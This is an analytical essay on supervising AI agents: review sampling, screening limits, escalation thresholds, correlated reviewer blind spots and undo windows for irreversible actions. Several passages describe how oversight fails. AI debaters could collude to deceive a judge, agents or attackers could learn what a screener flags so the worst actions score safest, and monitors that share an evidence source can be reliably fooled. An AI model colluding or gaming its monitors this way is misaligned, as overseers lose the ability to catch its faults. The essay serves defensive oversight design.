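Chains of AI systems can also fail without any deception. *Minimal Oversight* treats each step in a workflow as a noisy channel. A step that gets 80% of yes/no tasks right has a capacity of 0.28 bits per task. If a reviewer checks every output and catches 70% of the errors, accuracy rises to 94% and capacity to 0.67 bits. By the data-processing inequality, a chain can carry no more information than its weakest step, so a chain of two reviewed steps and one unreviewed one carries at most 0.28 bits, even if the reviewed steps improve.

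Ordinary workflows fall short of the ceiling because reaching it requires an error-correcting code that runs from one end of the chain to the other, and a series of agents handing over finished work has none. Without one, the three steps together get about 73% of tasks right, which corresponds to only 0.16 bits.

Reviewing the weak step improves the output but hides how weak the step is, which Azevedo calls *masking*. In his worked case, an agent gets 66.7% of its outputs right and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so 90% of the delivered outputs are right. Anyone who judges the agent by the delivered outputs will overestimate its accuracy by a factor of 90/66.7 = 1.35.

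In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that based autonomy on corrected results granted 36% too much of it. Masking also grew with depth when each step worked on the previous step's corrected output. Azevedo multiplies the ratios along a five-step chain to get 14.3, but that figure is hard to interpret because an agent that is right two thirds of the time cannot look fourteen times better than it is.

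The local control that makes hierarchies work also masks faults from the top. When lower layers correct 95% of faults, the top supervisor is spared information she could not have handled, but she also does not see the agents getting worse. She will notice only when the layers below her run out of time to make corrections. Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction at every handover, so that a decline shows up while reviewers are still compensating for it. This requires someone to judge a sample of uncorrected work separately.

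### Layers that share a model

Layers of checking multiply protection only if they miss different faults. Suppose each of three AI reviewers misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, one fault in 1,000 gets past all three. But if their misses include a shared blind spot covering 6% of faults, about 6% get past, or sixty times as many. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison that found 60% agreement on wrong answers, which suggests that this much overlap is possible even between different models. Copies of one model would probably overlap more.

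Average quality can hide the effect of a shared source. In Azevedo's simulation of two parallel steps that depend on the same source, the shared source lowered average quality by less than 1%, but when it failed, quality dropped by 29% where the steps rejoined. He recommends measuring how the final step performs when the source is wrong, and correcting the source before adding checks at the end.

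Using the same model at every layer may preserve more of an instruction's intention on the way down, because copies of the same model probably read it in much the same way. An organisation that does this may therefore improve *a* while weakening its checks.

Supervisors can also side with those they supervise. In a 1986 model by the economist Jean Tirole, which Mookherjee describes, a worker bribes a supervisor to suppress evidence that would cost the worker money. If the worker gains 10 from the concealment, the owner has to offer the supervisor at least 10 to disclose the evidence. On average, this costs the owner nothing if the supervisor does not mind risk, but the cost rises the more he dislikes it. AI systems might collude without a bribe. Engels and colleagues note that two advanced debaters could cooperate to deceive their judge, a possibility their experiments leave out.

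The economists' remedies for collusion have supervisors at the same level check one another, instead of adding checks from above. Mookherjee describes one model that adds external auditors to cross-check internal ones, and another in which neighbouring supervisors have overlapping responsibilities. In the second model, collusion no longer limits an organisation's size, because the organisation can widen without adding layers. For AI reviewers, this would mean giving models from different developers some of the same work and having a person look at the cases where they disagree, though that person would still miss faults that all the models overlook.

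## Screening, sampling and escalation

However an organisation arranges its layers, its people read only a fraction of what the agents do, and someone has to decide which fraction. The simplest method is to pick at random.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share *p* of an agent's actions has a certain fault, and a reviewer reads *n* actions chosen at random. The chance that none of them has the fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. If the fault affects one action in 100, she must read about 300 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The formula does not depend on the total number of actions the agent takes.

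At thirty seconds each, a reviewer can read 960 actions in an eight-hour day, so she will probably find any fault that occurs in more than one in 320 actions. This holds whether five agents take 7,200 actions that day or a thousand agents take 1.44 million. But the harm done before she finds the fault grows with volume. At a rate of one in 320, five agents make about 22 such mistakes in the day, and a thousand agents make 4,500.

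If she reads *n* random actions and finds no fault, she can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3/*n*. This assumes that she recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only 65% of them, she needs about 4.6/*p* actions, instead of 3/*p*, to rule out a fault rate of *p* with the same confidence. It also assumes that the actions are independent. If her 960 actions come from only twenty long runs, and a fault affects either all of a run or none of it, she effectively has twenty observations and could easily miss a fault that affects one run in ten.

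Sampling is a poor defence against a single catastrophic action, because the chance of catching it is the share of actions sampled. That is 13% with the five agents and one in 1,500 with the thousand. Unless actions wait for approval, the reviewer would also read even a sampled action too late to prevent it.

### Scoring everything, checking a little

Screening can direct the reviewer to the actions most likely to be faulty. Suppose one in twenty of the five agents' 7,200 daily actions is faulty, and software checks them all, flagging 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 1,008 actions, of which 324 are faulty. The reviewer has time for 960 of them. If she recognises 90% of the faults she reads, and her errors are independent of the software's, she catches about 278 of the day's 360 faults. If she had read 960 actions at random, she would have caught about 43.

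Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, an unreviewed preprint, derives a limit on what screening can add. A cheap check scores *K* records, and an expensive one then verifies *B* of them. A share *p* of the records is informative, meaning that verifying them teaches something. For an overseer, these would be the faulty actions. Screening quality *J* is the mutual information, in bits per record, between the score and whether the record is informative. If each verified informative record contributes *I* bits, the total gain is at most

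*B* × *I* × (*p* + √(½ ln 2 × *JK*/*B*)).

The bracket is an upper bound on the *hit rate*, the share of verified records that are informative. Its base term, *p*, is the hit rate expected from random picks. The other term, when multiplied by *B*, grows as the square root of *J* × *K* × *B*.

Suppose one record in 100 is informative, the software screens 10,000 records, and people verify 100. Without screening, about one of the 100 verified records would be informative. If the score carries 0.001 bits per record, *JK*/*B* is 0.1 and the ceiling on the informative share of verified records rises from 1% to about 20%.

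The limit follows from the data-processing inequality, which implies that the software's decision to select a record or not can carry no more information about the record than its score does. If the selected records, a share *B*/*K* of the total, have a hit rate of *q*, selection carries at least *B*/*K* × *D* bits per record, where *D* is the relative entropy, a measure in bits of how far *q* is from *p*. By Pinsker's inequality, *D* is at least (2/ln 2)(*q* − *p*)², and solving for *q* − *p* gives the square root.

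That last inequality is loose when informative records are rare. In the example, *D* can be at most 0.1 bits, and solving for *q* directly gives a maximum hit rate of about 6.5%. The 20% upper bound is valid, but this screener could not reach it without a score that carried at least six times as much information.

A proof by You shows that the simple policy of verifying the *B* records with the highest scores achieves gains that grow at the same square-root rate, though with a smaller constant. The proof applies when the score is only weakly informative, the number of records is very large and their contents are independent. It also holds the ratio *B*/*K* fixed, so it does not show that screening more records for the same amount of verification raises the hit rate as the square root of *K*.

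The benefit of screening more records depends on how often the screener gives an exceptionally high score. People verify only the top few records, and if scores follow a bell curve, the best hundred out of a million score only a little higher than the best hundred out of ten thousand. For bell-curve scores, You's approximation gives a hit rate of about 2% in the example, and about 2.5% if the software screens a hundred times as many records. The benefit of a larger pool grows only as the square root of a logarithm. If the scores have a heavy tail, so that a few records score far above the rest, the benefit can grow as a power of the pool's size. For a Pareto distribution with exponent 4, the same hundredfold increase multiplies the gain from screening by three or four, compared with 1.5 for the bell curve.

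You suggests that if doubling the pool barely improves the best few candidates, more screening is not worthwhile. A screener that is confident about a few actions may therefore help an overseer more than one that is slightly better than chance on all of them.

### How much to review, and where

Rearranging the formula for delivered quality in *Minimal Oversight* gives a minimum review share. With an agent accuracy of σ, a catch rate of *c* and a target quality of *q*, the reviewer must check at least

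(*q* − σ) / ((1 − σ)*c*)

of the outputs. With σ at 0.55, *c* at 0.65 and *q* at 0.80, this is the 85% from the earlier example. If the target rises to 0.90, the formula gives 120%. Even reviewing everything would deliver only 0.84, so the organisation would need a better agent, a better reviewer or a lower target.

The formula assumes that she picks outputs at random. To deliver 80 good outputs out of 100, she has to correct 25 errors. She catches 65% of the errors she reviews, so she has to review about 38 faulty outputs, which means reviewing 85% of the work if she picks at random. If a perfect screener sent her only faulty outputs, she would review 38%. With a real screener, her share would be somewhere between the two.

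Azevedo also asks how to spread oversight over tasks the agent does well and tasks it does badly. In his solution, the amount of work to delegate under review is proportional to σ√(σ(1 − σ)), where σ is the probability that the agent is right. This amount peaks when the agent is right 75% of the time. It is 77% of the peak for tasks the agent gets right half the time, and 64% for tasks it gets right 95% of the time. He explains that reviewers rarely find errors in very strong work, while very weak work mostly has to be redone.

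The exact shape comes from his assumption that the burden of oversight rises with the square of the work delegated, weighted by a statistical measure that is largest when σ is near 0 or 1. He supports the theory with simulations, not measurements of real reviewers. His separate rule for which outputs to review first ranks them by 1/(σ(1 − σ)). This expression is smallest at σ = 0.5, where uncertainty is greatest, although he describes the rule as concentrating on the most uncertain outcomes.

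A simpler calculation also favours middling competence. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes by hand. An agent's output costs nothing to produce, but an error that gets through costs 200 minutes of later work. Reviewing an output takes ten minutes and finds every error, and a wrong output then has to be redone by hand. The average cost in minutes is:

| Agent's accuracy | Do it by hand | Accept unreviewed | Review |
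|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 10 | 13 |
| 90% | 60 | 20 | 16 |
| 70% | 60 | 60 | 28 |
| 50% | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 10% | 60 | 180 | 64 |

When an error loses 200 minutes, review saves the most time if the agent is right 70% of the time, beating the best alternative by 32 minutes. At 95% accuracy review isn't worthwhile, and at 10% it is better for the person to do the task herself. When an error loses 2,000 minutes, review saves the most time at 97% accuracy, so for high-stakes work it is better to concentrate reviewers on highly accurate agents than on moderately accurate ones.

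### Deferring to a person

Many systems escalate a case when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, even if the human reviewer would do no better. In *learning to defer*, developers train a system to compare its expected performance with the reviewer's and hand over a case only when the reviewer's advantage justifies the time she would spend on it.

Suppose an AI system has a 60% chance of being right about one case and an 85% chance about another, while a human reviewer's chances are 55% and 99%. The reviewer has time for only one of them. A confidence threshold sends her the 60% case, which gives an average of 1.40 correct answers out of two. Learning to defer sends her the other case, which raises the average to 1.59. But this method needs data on where people do well, and nobody has collected any for many kinds of agent work.

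Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a preprint from the company Scale AI, use the confidence threshold but choose it by testing the AI system and its reviewers together. If the software escalates a share *e* of cases, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

(1 − *e*)*a* + *eh*,

where *a* is the AI system's accuracy on the cases it keeps and *h* is the reviewers' success rate on the cases they receive. They look for the threshold that reaches a target reliability with the least review.

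The researchers tried this on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen AI systems answered every question and stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers set each system's threshold on half the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target to allow for chance. They then tested the fixed threshold on the other half, where a statistical lower bound on reliability, not just the average, had to clear the target.

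GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly by itself, and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Despite the similar accuracy of the two systems, people would have to read 96 more cases per 1,000 with GPT-5.4.

No clinician reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assume that reviewers get 90% of them right, so no threshold could reach a target above 90%. They apply this rate at every threshold, though they note that escalated cases may be harder than average. To make the assumed rate easier to check, their method also calculates the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system would still qualify.

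Much of the review is needed for the safety margin. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, sending them about 20% of cases at random would bring either system to 76% accuracy on average. Reaching 81%, the target plus the margin, would take about 48%. Using stated confidence to select cases lowers that share by roughly nine percentage points for GPT-5.4 and nineteen for Sonnet 5. If the two systems only just reach 81%, nearly a quarter of the unreviewed answers are still wrong, so a low review share at a modest target does not show that the unreviewed work is safe.

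Testing escalation thresholds on saved answers suits work that a person can judge once it is finished. Chatrath and colleagues could try every threshold on the same answers because escalating an answer did not change it. When a supervisor interrupts an agent partway through a task, everything after that changes, so each escalation rule needs its own runs or a simulation. Chatrath and colleagues also fix the threshold before the final test, so it does not respond when a queue builds up. In Wang and Rachev's model, the threshold rises with the backlog.

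### Faults that the screener shares

Screening by an AI system's stated confidence catches only mistakes for which the system reports some doubt. An agent that has misread its instructions may still report high confidence, so its work passes the threshold. Screening with a second model helps only if that model fails on different cases, and the same condition applies to layers of AI supervisors.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, another preprint, write the chance that two checks both miss a fault as

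Pr(*M*₁) × Pr(*M*₂ | *M*₁),

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the events that each check misses it. The last factor is how often the later check fails on faults that have already slipped past the earlier one. Overall accuracy does not reveal it. An organisation can measure it by planting faults, keeping those that the screener misses, and seeing how many of them the reviewers find.

One study examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. The researchers estimated that an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had not used could have found the fault in 70 of the runs. A language model did the annotation, and nobody reran the tasks with such a judge, so this figure is a better guide to where to look for improvements than to how large they would be. It still suggests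 giving a screener the test results and the state of the files instead of the agent's own account of its work.

In a study of payment approvals, every reliable way of fooling the automated monitors used a source of evidence that the monitors shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%. Another preprint found that agents flagged explicit errors from their tools in 91% of trials, but flagged plausible wrong values in only 59%. Screeners built on similar models may have the same weakness, in which case they would escalate most explicit errors to reviewers but miss many of the plausible wrong values.

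You's limit also assumes that nobody designs records to score well. If an agent or an attacker can learn what the screener looks for, the worst actions may get the safest scores, and reading only flagged records would then be worse than reading records at random.

For this reason, a reviewer should spend part of her time checking actions that the screening software has passed. In the earlier example, the software leaves 6,192 actions unflagged, and 36 of them are faulty. If she reads 100 of these a day at random and recognises 90% of the faults, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one within about six days. She can then investigate why the software missed it.

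### Harms with no track record

Developers tune a screener on past faults, so they cannot tune it on a harm that has never occurred. Testing does not fill this gap. If a severe failure never appears in the 375 cases that Chatrath and colleagues held back for testing, its rate could still be as high as 0.8%. To show that it occurs less than once in 100,000 cases, they would need about 300,000 cases without one. Their framework lets an organisation add a limit on severe failures, but proving that a system stays within a strict limit would take that much evidence.

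Rarity also means that most alarms are false, even when the screening software is designed to detect the right harms. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the software flags 90% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. A reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each alarm would need more than nine hours, on average, to find one harmful action, and she is unlikely to be reading closely after a thousand false alarms.

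She can instead escalate actions according to their consequences. Suppose 0.5% of the five agents' actions are irreversible, such as deleting a backup or emailing every customer. She would read all 36 of these each day before they take effect, however confident the agents are and however rare the harm, and this would take her 18 minutes. The method works only if someone has listed the irreversible actions correctly, and it would miss a series of small reversible steps that together do lasting damage.

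## Limiting what has to be supervised

An organisation can also change the work instead of increasing the overseer's capacity. Under Ashby's condition, *I*(D;R) ≥ *H*(D) − *K* − *h*, her responses must cover the uncertainty in the disturbances, *H*(D), minus what safeguards remove without her, *K*, and what she can tolerate, *h*. Limits on the agents reduce how much her responses must cover. Some limits also reduce the volume of work, slow the growth of faults or give her more time to respond, effects the condition leaves out.

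### Fewer faults, fewer actions, less time

Narrow permissions reduce the variety of the disturbances. In an earlier example, an agent chose each action from 1,024 options, of which sixteen were harmful in different ways. If its owner withdraws the permissions needed for twelve of those sixteen, the overseer needs five responses instead of seventeen, and the uncertainty about harm falls from 0.18 bits per action to about 0.045. This protection holds even if an attacker redirects the agent. But withdrawing a permission usually blocks useful actions along with harmful ones. For example, removing an agent's ability to send email prevents it from writing to every customer by mistake, but also from answering individual customers.

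Standard formats mainly cut the time per review. Suppose the five coding agents submit each action as a short form that names the file, the change and the reason. If each check then takes ten seconds instead of thirty, the developer can check 40% of the agents' 900 actions an hour instead of 13%. Software can also reject forms with missing or impossible entries, which reduces the variety that reaches her. But a form leaves out anything it has no field for.

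Capping the number of agents or their rate of action reduces the number of actions to review. The developer can review 120 actions an hour. Five agents capped at 24 actions an hour each would fill all her time, and if the actions arrived at random, the queue would not settle at a stable length. A cap of 19 would keep her about 80% busy, but each agent would then run at about a tenth of its normal speed.

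A rate cap also slows any fault that compounds with each action. If the gap doubled with each order, and the warehouse agent ordered every two hours instead of every hour, the gap would grow fourfold during a four-hour response delay instead of sixteenfold. Cutting the number of agents doesn't have this effect, because each remaining fault grows as fast as before.

A time limit on each agent restricts how long its faults can grow. If the warehouse agent shuts down after two hours, the gap grows at most fourfold, even if the supervisor is away for the weekend. That protection disappears if the replacement agent starts from the same order history or saved notes, because it inherits the fault.

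### Twenty approvals instead of five hundred

An overseer can check reversible actions after they take effect, but has to check irreversible ones beforehand. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, of which 20 are irreversible, such as paying a supplier. Reading all 500 at thirty seconds each would take more than four hours, while reading only the 20 would take ten minutes. If one action in twenty is faulty, the uncertainty the overseer has to resolve in advance falls from about 143 bits a day to about six.

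The other 480 actions include about 24 faulty ones, and somebody has to notice those before it is too late to undo them. Suppose faults come to light at random times, through failed tests or complaints. The number that become permanent each day depends on the undo window, meaning how long an action stays reversible:

| Undo window | Faults take 8 hours to notice, on average | Faults take 2 days to notice, on average |
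|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 8.8 | 20.3 |
| 24 hours | 1.2 | 14.6 |
| 7 days | almost none | 0.7 |

The 20 irreversible actions contain only about one fault a day, so with a 24-hour window and faults that take two days on average to notice, nearly all the permanent faults would come from the actions that nobody approved. To let fewer than one fault in 100 become permanent, the window has to be about 4.6 times the average time to notice a fault.

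A waiting period lets a reviewer cancel an irreversible action before it takes effect. For example, the agent's software might hold each message to customers for an hour before sending it. The reviewer has as many actions to check as before but more time to check them, and the wait achieves nothing if nobody checks the actions during it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends planning such cancellation windows before deployment, along with other means of recovery. It also argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more independent review it deserves beforehand.

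### Which actions can be undone

The figure of 20 depends on sorting the actions correctly. In their preprint *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for undoing an action exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A public message fails the third condition even if the agent deletes it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds a middle category of *compensatable* actions, such as sending a mistaken notification that a second message can cancel, and warns designers not to give users the illusion that they can undo everything.

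Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. They placed 333 in the safest class, which covers read-only tools, and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. When one of them rated a sample again with an AI system's help, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class and six put it in a more reversible one. Anyone who draws up a list of irreversible actions will probably face similar doubts about which actions belong on it.

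They also replayed recorded test runs by one AI model to see how often a gate based on such ratings would have paused for approval. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have paused at 1,904 of 8,761 actions, or 22%. At that rate, an agent taking 500 actions a day would need about 109 approvals, or nearly an hour of reading. This gate was stricter than the one in the example above because it also stopped compensatable actions. A simpler gate that only distinguished reading from writing would have paused 1,895 times, so sorting actions by reversibility saved the reviewer no work.

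The stricter gate would have paused at all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could trace to planted attacks, while the simpler gate would have paused at 18. The stricter gate would have caught the other 11 only because it treated web visits as a possible way to leak data.

Undoing an action can also cause harm once other people have built on it. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the saved copy erased a colleague's later edits. A merge kept the edits when they were in a different paragraph, but could not resolve overlapping ones. An action may therefore stop being safely reversible long before its backup expires.

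Many systems have no undo function. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback. Even fewer offered a way to reverse effects outside the system, such as a payment.

### Giving up the lower levels

A reviewer who approves only 20 of 500 actions gives up direct control of the other 480. The argument for accepting this is that people need to control the goals and essential variables, but not every decision that serves them.

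Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. They arrange goals in levels, with operational goals such as a delivery route at the bottom, tactical and strategic goals above, and ideals at the top. Losing control at one level need not mean losing it at the next. If a delivery company's truck crashes, a replacement can still deliver the goods. Chin and colleagues would let AI systems set operational goals, subject to human checks, because people can judge these goals soon after the event, whereas a bad strategic goal is much harder to recognise.

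A higher level survives failures below it only if it has enough reserves. In their account, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably still have reached New York. Similarly, the delivery company can replace one truck, but not most of its fleet after an earthquake. Companies that rely on the same AI model may be closer to the earthquake case, because a flaw in the model could stop all their agents at once. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three developers supplied 88% of the business market for access to language models in late 2025.

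Small decisions can also add up to a bad outcome even when none looks important. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model ran a small office shop for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the shop lost money.

Totals can reveal this kind of loss. Suppose an agent decides 500 refunds a day and overpays by ten cents on average, while legitimate refunds typically vary by about ten dollars. Nobody could see the bias in a single refund. Over *n* refunds, the excess grows to 0.1*n* dollars, but chance variation only to about 10√*n* dollars. After 40,000 refunds, or 80 days, the excess is $4,000 and chance variation is about $2,000. A supervisor who knows what refunds ought to cost would probably notice by then, though she would have learned nothing useful in the first week.

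Checking totals helps less when the delegated decisions also change the standard the totals are checked against. If the company bases each quarter's refund budget on the previous quarter's spending, any excess becomes part of the next budget and nobody notices it. Chin and colleagues describe a similar drift in organisations that use AI systems to write their strategies. Such systems tend to favour what is easy to measure, such as revenue growth and lower costs, so the stated goals can move away from what the organisation values "without any single decision being clearly wrong". Chin and colleagues also see loss of control by humanity as a whole partly as the accumulation of many local delegations, each of which may be reasonable.

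This objection does not show that people should keep every low-level decision. In their preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may still have real decision rights, alternatives to the AI system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By that standard, delegating work is something people can undo for a while.

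How long organisations can take back work they have handed to an AI system depends partly on whether they keep the skill to do it. In trials that Chin and colleagues cite, people who had used an AI assistant solved 57% of fraction problems after researchers withdrew it without warning, compared with 73% for people who had never had one. Chin and colleagues advise organisations to hand over work in small steps, reverse any step that makes results worse, and keep a fallback in case they have to stop using the AI system.

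### What limits cost, and who can afford them

Reviewing all 500 actions a day takes four hours longer than reviewing 20. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, the extra review costs $240 a day. It saves the company money only if it prevents more than $240 a day in harm that the company would bear. When customers or the public bear most of the harm, a rival that reviews only 20 actions has lower costs and can charge less, even if full review would be better for society.

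Chin and colleagues describe the same pressure in warfare, where each side reasons that it must use AI because the other side might. They compare this to the nuclear arms race, in which competition raised the danger for everyone. But they caution that talk of an "AI race" may be mostly rhetoric.

If a limit binds every competitor, no one gains an advantage by loosening it. Trading halts on US stock markets work this way. Reid and colleagues explain why such limits are harder to arrange for AI agents. An organisation can limit its own agents as it likes, but when agents from several organisations meet in a shared marketplace, limits depend on rules that all of them accept. On the open internet, no central authority exists to set those rules. The EU's requirements for high-risk systems would bind competitors alike, but they do not apply yet.

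Coding agents provide some evidence that limits loosen. In 2026 Anthropic replaced approval prompts with an automatic check as the default in its coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that the agent was working on its own for longer. Many users had also switched the prompts off themselves.

Lifting this limit may have reduced safety only slightly, because the automatic check in Anthropic's experiment blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers refused. Competition was not necessarily responsible for the change, because users would want fewer interruptions even if Anthropic had no rivals.

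Other businesses have kept tight limits, including most of the teams in Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed agents. A company that removes people too quickly can also lose out to competitors. Chin and colleagues describe how Klarna, a payments company, reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer-service chats. The company cut back on staff, but service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and it started hiring people again. Klarna had a commercial reason to change course because the poor service affected its own customers. It would have had less reason if the errors had harmed other people.
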